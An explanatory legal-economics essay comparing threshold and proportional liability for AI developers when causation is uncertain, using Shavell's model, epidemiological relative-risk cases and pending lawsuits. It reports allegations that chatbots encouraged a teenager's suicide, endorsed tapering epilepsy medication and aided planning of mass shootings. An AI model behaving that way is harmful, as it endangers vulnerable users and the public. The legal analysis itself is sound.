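# All-or-nothing and proportional liability when it is uncertain whether an AI developer caused the harm

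## The two rules and the choice between them

All-or-nothing liability and proportional liability are two ways of setting damages when a court cannot be sure that the defendant caused the harm. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the defendant pays the victim's whole loss or nothing. Under proportional liability, the defendant pays the loss multiplied by the probability that it caused the loss. Courts in the United States, Britain and other common-law countries normally use an all-or-nothing rule, with the cut-off at a 50% probability that the defendant caused the loss. The choice between the rules now matters in practice for AI developers, because people sue them over frauds, deaths and shootings, which are kinds of harm that also occurred before AI models existed.

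### What a claimant must prove

People who want damages for an injury usually sue in tort, the part of private law that deals with wrongs outside contract. The most common tort is negligence, which makes a defendant liable only for harm it caused by failing to take due care, the level of precaution the court requires. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) splits a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and injury.

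Duty is a legal obligation to take care towards the person who got hurt. Courts read it broadly, so defendants seldom contest it. However, a company usually has no duty to stop a third party from causing harm, and this exception matters for chatbots. Breach is the failure to take due care. For someone who builds AI models, Choi expects the standard to be what a reasonably prudent modeler would have done, which includes commonly used techniques but not research that practitioners have not yet adopted. Injury means an actual loss, so carelessness that hurts nobody doesn't support a claim. Courts also often reject claims for purely financial losses that don't result from a physical injury.

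To prove causation, the claimant must show both but-for and proximate cause. But-for cause is a question of fact, and means that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Proximate cause means that the link between conduct and injury is not too remote or unforeseeable to justify liability. The two rules use only the probability of but-for causation. A court that finds the harm unforeseeable will dismiss the claim however likely it is that the defendant caused it.

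Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it did not breach a duty of care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. According to the paper, AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts hesitate to extend the list. Product liability mixes strict and negligence-like standards, and it is unsettled whether an AI system counts as a product. The claimant has to prove causation under all of these standards.

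To assess causation under strict liability, the court asks what would have happened without the defendant's activity. Under negligence, it asks what would have happened if the defendant had carried on the same activity with due care. The negligence question often yields a lower probability of causation, since a careful developer's model would also have caused some of the harm.

The claimant must prove that each of these points is more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities or, in American law, the preponderance of the evidence. In *All-or-Nothing, or Something*, Pelled (2021) calls this a "winner takes all" rule. If the court finds a 51% probability of causation, the claimant recovers as much as they would at 99%, but at exactly 50% they recover nothing.

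### The two formulas and a running example

Write L for the victim's loss and c for the probability of causation, the chance, given the evidence, that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's activity (strict liability) or carelessness (negligence). Then:

- Threshold rule: damages = L if c > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
- Proportional liability: damages = c × L.

The vocabulary comes largely from the economist Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability*. The threshold rule is one kind of all-or-nothing rule. Another would be a rule under which a court awards either full damages or none based on both c and other factors, such as the size of the loss. Legal writers also call proportional liability "proportionate damages", "probabilistic recovery" and "the expected value rule", among other names, and a drafter searching for precedents will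 need all of them.

Proportional liability, as used here, changes only the treatment of but-for causation. The claimant still has to prove duty, breach and loss in the ordinary way before the court multiplies the award by c. Some courts already do something similar in limited settings, for example under the loss-of-chance doctrine.

Criminals use AI for scams and fraud, but systematic data on how often are scarce (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*), so the figures in this example are made up. Suppose that 60 frauds a year would succeed without a certain developer's model, and that 100 succeed with it available. Each costs its victim $1 million, and no one can tell which frauds are the extra 40. That last assumption is fairly realistic, since van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person whose bank login is stolen with the help of AI may never learn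 that AI was involved. Suppose also that liability is strict and that the court accepts stolen money as a loss it can award damages for.

The developer has caused 40 frauds, or $40 million of harm. Nothing in the evidence separates one victim from another, so c is the same for all of them:

c = (100 − 60) / 100 = 40%

Under the threshold rule, each of the 100 victims sues, shows a 40% probability that the developer caused the harm, and loses, so the developer pays nothing. Under proportional liability, each victim receives 40% of $1 million, or $400,000, and the developer pays $40 million in total.

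The zero does not average out over many cases the way occasional court mistakes in both directions would, because all 100 claims fail for the same reason. Next year's claims will fail too, as long as c stays under the line. In Shavell's model of accident risk, when c is regularly above the line, the error is reversed and the defendant pays for more harm than it caused.

The 40% figure depends on strict liability. Suppose the developer was careless about monitoring its accounts for abuse, and proper monitoring would have stopped 10 of the extra 40 frauds. Under negligence, the relevant harm is those 10, so the probability of causation drops to 10% and the proportional bill to $10 million. If a statute uses "probability of causation" without specifying which comparison it means, the bill in this case could be either $10 million or $40 million.

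### Probability of causation, fault shares and the victim's own fault

Courts have other reasons for making a defendant pay part of a loss, and it is easy to mistake them for proportional liability.

Suppose that, for one fraud from the example, logs now prove that the model wrote the deceptive message, that the victim's bank released the payment despite an internal alarm, and that the fraud would have failed if either had not happened. Both companies caused the loss, and c is 100% for each. A court may still divide the $1 million between them by how badly each behaved, say 30% to the developer and 70% to the bank, so that the developer's share is $300,000. This 30% is a degree of fault, which is a judgment about blame among parties who all certainly contributed, whereas the 40% in the running example reflects doubt about whether the developer had anything to do with a given loss. Perfect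 evidence would turn the 40% into either zero or 100% but would not change the 30%.

Many courts also reduce damages when the victim was careless. If the victim of the fraud had ignored a clear warning from the bank, a court might take off 20%. That reduction is unrelated to doubt about causation either way, and a court could apply it on top of proportional liability, which would give 0.4 × 0.8 × $1 million = $320,000. Under the threshold rule, the reduction would not come into play because the claim fails at c = 40%.

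A defendant can make these arguments together, as a current case shows. The parents of Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had encouraged him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI's answer denied that ChatGPT caused the death and cited his own account of suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it. OpenAI also pleaded, in a passage that TechSpot quotes, that his misuse of the product caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part".

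Under proportional liability, these arguments would apply at different steps. The earlier suicidal thoughts bear on c because they bear on background risk, the risk of the same harm without the defendant's activity or carelessness. The alleged misuse concerns the victim's conduct, and if it contributed only in part, it could at most reduce the award. A court that used the same fact both to lower c and to reduce the award for the victim's fault would count it twice, so whoever drafts a proportional rule has to guard against this. The danger is smaller under the threshold rule, because a finding of causation raises c to 100% before the court considers the victim's conduct.

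### AI lawsuits in which causation is in dispute

The number of lawsuits has grown quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI in one week of October 2026. Many of these suits concern consumer protection and may never require proof that ChatGPT caused a particular injury, but the suits over deaths do require that proof.

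Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had lived with epilepsy for more than ten years, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a roughly 25-day plan to cut her anti-seizure drug from 400 milligrams a day to zero, and reassured her when symptoms appeared. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, the medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and the level of the drug in her body was low. Uncontrolled seizures raise the risk of such a death. But NDTV's *Woman Dies After Allegedly Reducing Epilepsy Medication On ChatGPT's Advice* reports that the mechanism is poorly understood and that stopping medication does not automatically lead to such a death, so part of the risk existed before the alleged advice.

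In the Wan case, the plaintiff must also prove that she would not have reduced the dose without ChatGPT. She might have done so anyway, because she feared that the drug was hurting her speech in job interviews. Suppose, for illustration, that a court thought it 70% likely that the lower dose caused the death and 70% likely that she would have kept to her dose without ChatGPT. If the two are independent, the probability of causation is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Each link is more likely than not, but a court that multiplied the probabilities would award nothing under the threshold rule and 49% of the loss under proportional liability.

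In the suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six, the argument is about whether the gunman had substitutes for ChatGPT. State authorities say that ChatGPT told him when and where he would find the most people and gave him information on his weapon. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports a statement from OpenAI's spokesman that the same information was available from public sources on the internet. This is in effect a but-for defense, that the gunman would have found the information anyway. The defense is stronger for isolated facts than for advice that a model fits to one person's plan, and the court would need evidence of how much of the exchange was such advice. The court may not reach this defense. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) describes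 the company's October 2026 motion to dismiss, which argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. If OpenAI wins on those grounds, the choice between the threshold rule and proportional liability will not affect the outcome.

The third dispute concerns an omission by OpenAI. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account for gun violence, and the company had shut it down without alerting the police. The shooter then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. WYSO's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports this sequence of events. In a complaint quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, the provincial government asserts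 that "One telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy".

The threshold rule requires more than "could have." The province would have to show that a report in mid-2025 probably would have prevented an attack the following February, which depends on what the police would have found and done, and on whether the effect would have lasted eight months. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked for the cases to go to British Columbia because they involve local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. That argument concerns where to hold the trial, but at each of these institutions someone else might have stopped the attack, or a warning might have had no effect. A probability of 20% or 30% would be a reasonable estimate in a case like this, and under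 the threshold rule the plaintiffs would recover nothing.

### Deterrence, compensation and fairness

Whether the zero in the fraud example is a defect depends on what liability is for. One aim is deterrence, which here means making a party expect to pay for the harm it causes. A party's expected liability is the average of what it would pay across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If expected liability equals expected harm, a company that cares only about money and can pay the damages will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

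Suppose the developer in the example could install a filter for $5 million a year that would stop 20 of the extra 40 frauds. The filter would save victims $20 million, so it is clearly worth installing. Under the threshold rule, the developer pays no damages with or without the filter, so installing it only adds $5 million to its costs. Under proportional liability, 80 frauds would now succeed, the model would account for 20 of them, and c would fall to 25%. Damages would drop from $40 million to 80 × $0.25 million, or $20 million, leaving the developer $15 million better off after paying for the filter.

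Proportional liability serves the separate aim of compensation less well. The developer pays the right total, but the money is not divided correctly among the victims. The 40 whom the model harmed each receive $0.4 million for a loss of $1 million, and the 60 whom it did not harm receive the same amount. The threshold rule gives all 100 nothing here, though at c = 60% it would fully compensate all of them.

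A third consideration is fairness. People can reasonably object to proportional liability because it can make a company pay a person it probably did not harm, even if its total payments match the harm it caused. They can object just as strongly to the all-or-nothing rule because it can let the company keep the gains from a product that did $40 million of damage. Shavell leaves compensation and fairness out of the model and measures social welfare only by the value of the activity, the cost of precautions and the losses from accidents. Pelled considers both and concludes that the better rule depends on the aim. Proportional liability gives better incentives when the parties and the court are equally uncertain about the facts, while corrective justice, the idea that a wrongdoer should repair the wrong done to a particular victim, favors the preponderance rule in most disputes.

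## Estimating the probability that a developer caused the harm

Both rules depend on c, the probability that the developer caused the harm. Under the threshold rule, a court only has to decide whether c is above 50%. Proportional liability requires the court to estimate c itself, and each ten percentage points of error changes the award by a tenth of the loss.

A court can estimate c in four steps:

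1. Fix the comparison world, meaning what the developer would have done instead and what else would have stayed the same.
2. Estimate the risk of the harm in the actual world and in the comparison world, for people in the claimant's position.
3. Compute the share of the actual risk that would have been absent from the comparison world.
4. Adjust that share for evidence about the individual case.

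American courts have done the second and third steps for decades in suits over vaccines and medical products. Cases against AI developers are harder because the comparison world is less obvious and researchers have measured few of the risks.

### The formula and the doubling test

Let r₁ be the risk with the defendant's activity (or with its carelessness, if the claim is for negligence) and r₀ the risk without it. Then:

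c = (r₁ − r₀) / r₁

The running example used the same formula with counts of frauds in place of risks. Of 100 frauds, 60 would have succeeded without the model, so c was 40%.

For c to exceed 50%, r₁ − r₀ must be more than half of r₁, so r₁ must be more than twice r₀, a requirement called the doubling test. Epidemiologists usually report the ratio r₁/r₀, called the relative risk, or R. In terms of R, the formula is c = 1 − 1/R. A relative risk of exactly 2 gives a c of 50%, which falls just short of the preponderance standard.

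The value of c depends on the baseline risk as well as the size of the increase. *Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman 2026) compares a patient whose risk rises from 30% to 55% through a doctor's negligence with one whose risk rises from 10% to 35%. The increase is 25 points for both, but c is 25/55, or 45%, for the first patient and 25/35, or 71%, for the second. The first would normally recover nothing, while the second would recover full damages.

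Claimants can run into this obstacle even when the background risk is below 50%, as the first patient does at 30%. Pressman notes that some courts wrongly believe otherwise. A background risk above 50% guarantees failure, because it cannot double without passing 100%. Subtracting without dividing gives 25% for both patients, which is too low an estimate of the probability that the doctor caused the harm. Almost all courts that award damages for a lost chance of recovery calculate them this way.

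### Marder and Manko

In *Marder v. G.D. Searle & Co.*, seventeen plaintiffs who had used a copper intrauterine device blamed it for injuries including pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs. Pressman puts the background risk of the disease at 3% and the risk with the device at between 3.9% and 5.7%. The plaintiffs received nothing, although these figures imply a probability c of between 23% (0.9/3.9) and 47% (2.7/5.7) that the device caused a user's disease.

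In *Marder v. G.D. Searle & Co.*, Judge Young (1986) treated a twofold increase in risk as equivalent to the burden of proof. One of Searle's witnesses had conducted a study and found relative risks of 1.9 for women who had ever used a copper device and 1.3 for women who had used no other kind. Young thought the lower figure more relevant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 3.0, which is consistent with both no effect and a tripled risk, so c, the probability that the device caused the injury, could be anything from zero to 67%. The plaintiffs pointed to the top of the interval, but Young dismissed this argument as speculation. After the jury failed to agree, Young entered judgment for Searle.

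The trial in *Marder* was about whether the device could cause these injuries at all, and Young found no sound evidence that it could, so the case is not a clear example of claimants who lost at a c of 23% to 47%. It does show that awards under proportional liability depend heavily on the exact relative risk. Relative risks of 1.3 and 1.9 led to the same result under the threshold rule, but under proportional liability the higher figure would have doubled the award. And if the true figure was 1.0, a court that used 1.3 would have charged Searle for nearly a quarter of the cost of infections that its device did not cause. A drafter can reduce this second danger by making the claimant first prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the product can cause this kind of harm.

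In *Manko v. United States* (1986), the plaintiff developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. The vaccine multiplied the risk by 3.396, so c was 1 − 1/3.396, or 71%, and the plaintiff received full damages. Proportional liability would have cut the award by 29%. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* (2011) cites the same decision as saying that with a relative risk of 2 or less, the vaccine would not be the probable cause. An earlier decision on the same syndrome, *Padgett v. United States* (1982), set the threshold at "2 or greater", which, read literally, includes a claimant whose c is exactly 50%.

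### Choosing the comparison world

The 40% in the running example assumes strict liability. Suppose instead that the claim is for negligence and the court decides that due care required the $5 million filter, which would have left 80 successful frauds. The comparison world then has a filtered model, so c is (100 − 80)/100, or 20%. The other 20 frauds that the model caused would have happened even if the developer had been careful, so the victims bear that loss under negligence. If these statistics are the only evidence, a negligence claimant can win under the threshold rule only if the missing precaution would have prevented more than half of the harm.

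Negligence claimants must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented their injury. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a developer that carelessly skips some safety testing and releases a model whose advice then injures someone. The claimant must prove both that the developer should have done the tests and that testing would have averted the injury, for instance because the developer would have held the model back or added a safeguard. This depends on several events, so their probabilities multiply, as they did in the Wan case. If there is an 80% chance each that the tests would have revealed the fault, that the developer would have acted on the result and that its fix would have worked, testing would have prevented only 51% of such injuries.

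Whichever standard applies, the comparison should hold everything else fixed, including other companies' models. Suppose 10 of the 60 background frauds depend on a rival's model. A study that compared the developer's model with no AI at all would put the background at 50 frauds and c at 50%, which is ten percentage points too high. A better study would compare the developer's model with whatever the criminals would have used instead.

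But-for causation also depends on what alternatives were available when the wrongdoer acted. A developer that is first to release a capability may have no rivals on the day of release but several by the time of the harm. But every developer could then argue that the wrongdoer would have used a rival's model instead, so a statute should specify whether courts take rival models into account when deciding causation.

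### Where the formula misleads

The formula can give the wrong result when an activity changes the timing of a harm, prevents some harms while causing others, or moves harm from one person to another.

Suppose that, with a model's help, criminals attack 100 hospitals in a year with ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. Without the model, they would have attacked only 60 of these hospitals that year, and 30 of those 60 several months later. The model added 40 attacks to the annual total, so the formula gives 40%. But it made a difference to 70 hospitals, because it also hastened 30 attacks. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland call the 40% the excess fraction, which is the share of cases that would not have occurred in the period at all without the exposure. They call the 70% the etiologic fraction, which is the share in which the exposure played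 a causal part, including cases that it only hastened.

The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for American judges, gives hastened disease as an example where the doubling test is unreliable. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a legal blog post, disputes this because researchers can calculate relative risks for specific periods after the first exposure. That helps where there are good records of timing, and monthly figures for the hospitals would show some of the shift in timing. Even then, the court has to adjust the loss as well as c, because a hospital attacked in June that would otherwise have been attacked in December has lost much less than one that would otherwise have escaped attack.

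The formula also requires that the defendant's conduct never prevented the harm. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2014) state this assumption in *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability* and give the exception of a driver who avoids an accident because he is going too fast. Exceptions may be more common with AI, because the same model can help both the people who cause harm and the people trying to avoid it. A filter that blocks scam messages might also stop the model from telling worried people that a message is a scam. Suppose that 10 of the 80 frauds that would have succeeded with the filter would have hit people whom the unfiltered model in fact warned in time. Then only 70 of the 100 actual victims would have lost their money even with the filter, so the lack of a filter caused 30 of the frauds, and c for each victim is 30% instead of 20%.

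Harm that moves from one victim to another has the same structure. If criminals use the model to pick different targets without committing more frauds, r₁ equals r₀ and the formula gives zero, although some of the actual victims would otherwise have been safe. In general, if q is the risk of harm that the activity prevents, then:

c = (r₁ − r₀ + q) / r₁

q cannot be calculated from group figures. For a rare harm, those figures are consistent with any c between the formula's result and 100%. The simple formula is better for deterrence, because the developer should pay for the net increase in harm. A court that wants to know whether the developer harmed this particular claimant should include q, if anyone can estimate it.

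### From group figures to one case

A relative risk describes a group, and the choice of group can decide the case. In *Marder*, the plaintiffs' main expert testified that infections were three to five times as common among women with intrauterine devices, which would put c at 67% to 80%. But about 38% of the women in the underlying study used the Dalkon Shield, a different and more dangerous device. CDC's *Elevated Risk of Pelvic Inflammatory Disease among Women Using the Dalkon Shield* reports that Dalkon Shield users had five times the risk of women using other types. Only one woman in the expert's study had used Searle's device, and she did not get the disease. A claimant who uses a study of chatbots in general to prove what one company's chatbot did is open to the same objection.

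Once the court has a figure for the right group, it can update it with evidence about the individual case. Under Bayes' rule, the court multiplies the odds that the defendant caused the harm, c/(1 − c), by how much more likely the evidence is if the defendant caused the harm than if it did not. In the running example, the odds are 40 to 60, or 2/3. Suppose a victim can prove from a log that the scammer used the model. All 40 scammers whose frauds depended on the model must have used it, and suppose 20 of the other 60 also used it but would have succeeded without it. Proof of use is then three times as likely if the model caused the fraud, so the odds rise to 2 and c rises to 67%. That makes it strong evidence of causation, but a third of the victims who have it would have lost their money anyway. If the log instead shows that the scammer never used the model, c is zero.

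A court should not count a fact again at this stage if it already used that fact to choose the group. For example, if the court took its background risk from a study of people with a history of depression, it cannot lower c again because the claimant had been depressed.

Group-level statistics will often not exist. Judge Young declined to require epidemiological evidence in every case, because doing so would handicap people who cannot afford to sponsor studies. The judge accepted that other sound evidence, such as a treating doctor's diagnosis, can be enough. In AI cases, the nearest equivalents are usage logs and testimony from people who knew the user. Estimates based on these alone will be rough.

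### A chatbot accused of contributing to a suicide

In the suit over Adam Raine's death, OpenAI relies on his earlier suicidal thoughts. Whether a high background risk lowers c depends on how the chatbot's effect varies between users. Suppose, with invented figures, that teenagers with earlier suicidal thoughts have a background risk of 10 in 10,000 a year and those without have a risk of 1 in 10,000. If heavy chatbot use adds 5 in 10,000 to both, c is 5/15, or 33%, for the first group and 5/6, or 83%, for the second. If it triples the risk in both groups, c is 67% in both, and the earlier thoughts make no difference to it. OpenAI's argument therefore needs evidence that the added risk does not rise in proportion to a user's background risk. It could rise at least that much, since a chatbot that goes along with what a user writes may do the most damage to people already in despair.

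Evidence of this kind is hard to get. A randomized trial would be unethical. Comparing users with non-users would probably overstate the effect, because people in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. For a negligence claim, it would be better to compare similar users of the same product before and after the company strengthened its safeguards, although other things may have changed at the same time.

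What the court compares the actual events with also depends on the claim. Under strict liability, the court asks what would have happened without the chatbot, when the person might have talked to a friend, another company's chatbot or nobody. Under negligence, it asks what would have happened if the chatbot had behaved as a careful developer would have designed it to, perhaps by ending the conversation or alerting a parent. The court then has to estimate the probability that this behavior would have prevented the death.

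The best evidence about an individual case will usually be the conversation. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts use the log of an interaction to find the point at which it departed from what the user had authorized. In one of the paper's scenarios, drawn from *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and a related suit, a companion chatbot drifts over long conversations into encouraging self-harm without any instruction from the user. A log like that supports a much higher c than one in which the user arrives already intending self-harm and the chatbot keeps suggesting sources of help. Neither log records the rest of the person's life, so a court might be able to conclude only that c lies between 30% and 60%. Under the threshold rule, the family would then receive full damages or nothing, depending on which figure in that range the judge or jury happened to choose.

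### An attacker with other sources of help

When someone uses a model to commit a crime, the developer can argue that the criminal would have succeeded without it, as OpenAI does in the Florida State University suits. Researchers test a version of this defense for biological weapons by measuring "uplift", which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet or other tools.

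*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group had internet access with AI tools blocked, while the other could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

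Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A doubling is roughly the effect that matters under the threshold rule, so the trial cannot settle whether AI has an effect that large.

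Other trials have produced larger ratios. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists ratios of 1.70 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, from a controlled trial combined with testing by experts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on work done entirely at a computer. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, which suggests that models help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. The table shows what c would be if a court treated each ratio as a relative risk.

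| Trial | Ratio | Implied c |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0% (0% to 62%) |
| Hong and colleagues, typical laboratory task, pooled | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | 30% (0% to 62%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 trial | 1.70 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4 trial | 2.53 | 60% |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 4.16 | 76% |

Two models from one company, released as part of the same generation, fall on opposite sides of the doubling line. But a court should not use the last column directly, because an attacker needs materials, money, time and the will to go through with the attack as well as success at the task, and some attackers would succeed without AI. The forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with only a twofold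 increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The claimant would lose with a twofold relative risk, which puts c at 50% rather than the 80% that a fivefold relative risk would give.

The participants in the laboratory trial also differ from the people likely to use defendants' models. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novices are the wrong people to study because models' help to experts matters more. An expert might gain less from a model at each step and still be much more likely to finish. The participants could also switch freely between three companies' models, so the result is weak evidence about any one developer. Because the classifiers were off, the result applies better to a developer that released a model without safeguards than to one that released a model with them.

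Results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, describes a trial in which people wrote virology protocols with AI help. They made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, though no one produced a complete protocol. This is evidence that the models are improving, but nobody can convert a count of errors into a relative risk of an attack.

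Even a perfect trial would measure only the average effect. A ratio of 1.42 could mean that AI helps everyone a little, or that it helps a few people a lot and the rest not at all. Nobody can tell which of the four participants who succeeded with AI would have failed without it, because each of them was in only one group. A court can use a trial's result as a starting value for c and to reject the claim that a model never makes any difference, but it has to adjust c using the facts of the case. The value of c would be well above the average if the attacker had failed for months with textbooks and then succeeded within days of opening an account. It would be lower if the attacker was a trained virologist who asked the model for a few facts.

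### When the evidence on causation is thin

Some legal scholars, including Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin writing about self-driving cars, argue that AI systems are too complex for courts to judge whether a developer was careless. Ramakrishnan answers that courts can look at accident rates and at the company's policies and release decisions without understanding the model's internals, just as they can judge whether an employee was careless without neuroscience. Courts also need such rates to apply the formula for c.

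Ramakrishnan gives somewhat more weight to a related argument about causation by the law professor Gabriel Weil. Weil argues that claimants will often lose under the negligence comparison because AI models are too opaque for anyone to trace an injury to a missing test. He therefore favors strict liability.

Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts often relax the proof of causation when the ordinary rules would shut out a whole class of plausible claims. If a company failed to warn of a danger, for example, many courts let the case go to the jury on weak evidence that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi went further and reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. Juries usually decide carelessness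 and causation in a single verdict, so strong proof of carelessness can make up for weak proof of causation. Ramakrishnan expects this to matter for AI in cases such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model may have made possible, or the suicide of a child who was already mentally ill.

If this is right, switching to strict liability could leave claimants worse off. They would no longer have to prove carelessness, but they might also lose the evidence that makes judges lenient about causation. Ramakrishnan admits that this part of the argument is speculative.

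This leniency does not raise c. Stremitzer and Tabbach consider negligence that raises the probability of an accident from 40% to 50%, so c is 20% and the victim should get nothing under the doubling test. Yet they report that courts often award full damages once the claimant proves that negligence increased the risk, and they cite *Zuchowicz* among the cases. In the running example, c is also 20% when the developer negligently omits the filter. A strict court would make that developer pay nothing, while a court that followed Calabresi could make it pay for all 100 frauds, though its negligence caused only 20. Proportional liability removes most of the reason for leniency, since a claimant with a c of 20% already recovers something. But a statute that introduces it has to specify whether these lenient doctrines survive, because a court that used one to treat causation as proved would again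 award the full loss.

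## Comparing what each rule makes a developer pay

Before anyone gets hurt, a developer decides whether to release a model and which safeguards to add, and its expected liability affects both decisions. In the running example, expected liability under the threshold rule was zero, although the model caused $40 million of harm. In a 1983 working paper, Shavell used an economic model to explain when a developer pays too little, when it pays too much, and how each error changes its behavior. He published the final version in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 1985.

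### One party against background risk

Shavell considers a single party whose activity can cause accidents, alongside a background source of the same kind of accident. The party might be a chemical plant that discharges a carcinogen, with ordinary medical x-rays as the background. The model applies equally to an AI developer. It has five quantities:

- p is the probability that the developer's activity causes an accident.
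- n is the probability that the background causes one.
- L is the loss from an accident.
- α (alpha) is the share of the developer's accidents whose origin the court cannot establish.
- β (beta) is the share of background accidents whose origin the court cannot establish.

Shavell calls accidents of unknown origin ambiguous. The court attributes all the others correctly, for instance because a usage log settles the matter. There are therefore four kinds of accident, with these probabilities:

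| | Origin clear | Origin ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Developer caused it | p(1 − α) | pα |
| Background caused it | n(1 − β) | nβ |

The probability of causation matters only for the ambiguous accidents. It is the developer's share of them:

c = pα / (pα + nβ)

In the running example, no one can tell any of the frauds apart, so α and β are both 1. The formula then reduces to p/(p + n), or 40/(40 + 60), which is the same 40% as before.

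When some accidents have a clear origin, c can differ greatly from the developer's share of all accidents. In Shavell's main example, p is 30% and n is 10%, so the developer causes three-quarters of all accidents. Suppose that two-thirds of the developer's accidents and half of the background accidents are ambiguous. The probabilities of ambiguous accidents are then 20% and 5%, and c is 20/25, or 80%. Now suppose that only a fifth of the developer's accidents are ambiguous, but three-quarters of the background ones are. The probabilities become 6% and 7.5%, and c drops to 44%. The developer is as dangerous as before, but victims can now prove that it caused most of its accidents, so it causes a smaller share of the ambiguous ones.

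A court should therefore estimate c for the ambiguous cases alone. If victims with logs have already won their suits, a study of all frauds will overstate the probability that the developer caused the frauds without logs.

### Expected liability under each rule

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the accidents it clearly caused whichever rule applies. This costs it p(1 − α)L on average. What it pays for ambiguous accidents depends on the rule:

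- Threshold rule, c above 50%: the developer pays for every ambiguous accident, including those from the background. Expected liability = p(1 − α)L + pαL + nβL = pL + nβL.
- Threshold rule, c at or below 50%: the developer pays for no ambiguous accident. Expected liability = p(1 − α)L = pL − pαL.
- Proportional liability: the developer pays c × L for every ambiguous accident. Expected liability = p(1 − α)L + (pα + nβ) × c × L = pL.

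The last line holds because c = pα / (pα + nβ), so multiplying c by (pα + nβ) gives pα. On average, the developer therefore pays an amount equal to the harm from the ambiguous accidents it caused.

In both versions of the example, the developer's expected harm is 30% of 1,000, or 300. Under the threshold rule, it pays 350 when c is 80% and 240 when c is 44%. Under proportional liability, it pays 300 in both. In the first version, it pays 100 for clear accidents and 25% × 800 = 200 for ambiguous ones. In the second, it pays 240 for clear accidents and 13.5% × 444 ≈ 60 for ambiguous ones.

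These errors affect whether the developer engages in the activity. An activity that does 300 of harm should go ahead if it is worth 320 to the developer, but a developer facing a bill of 350 would abandon it. If the activity is worth only 270, it should not go ahead, but a developer facing a bill of 240 would proceed.

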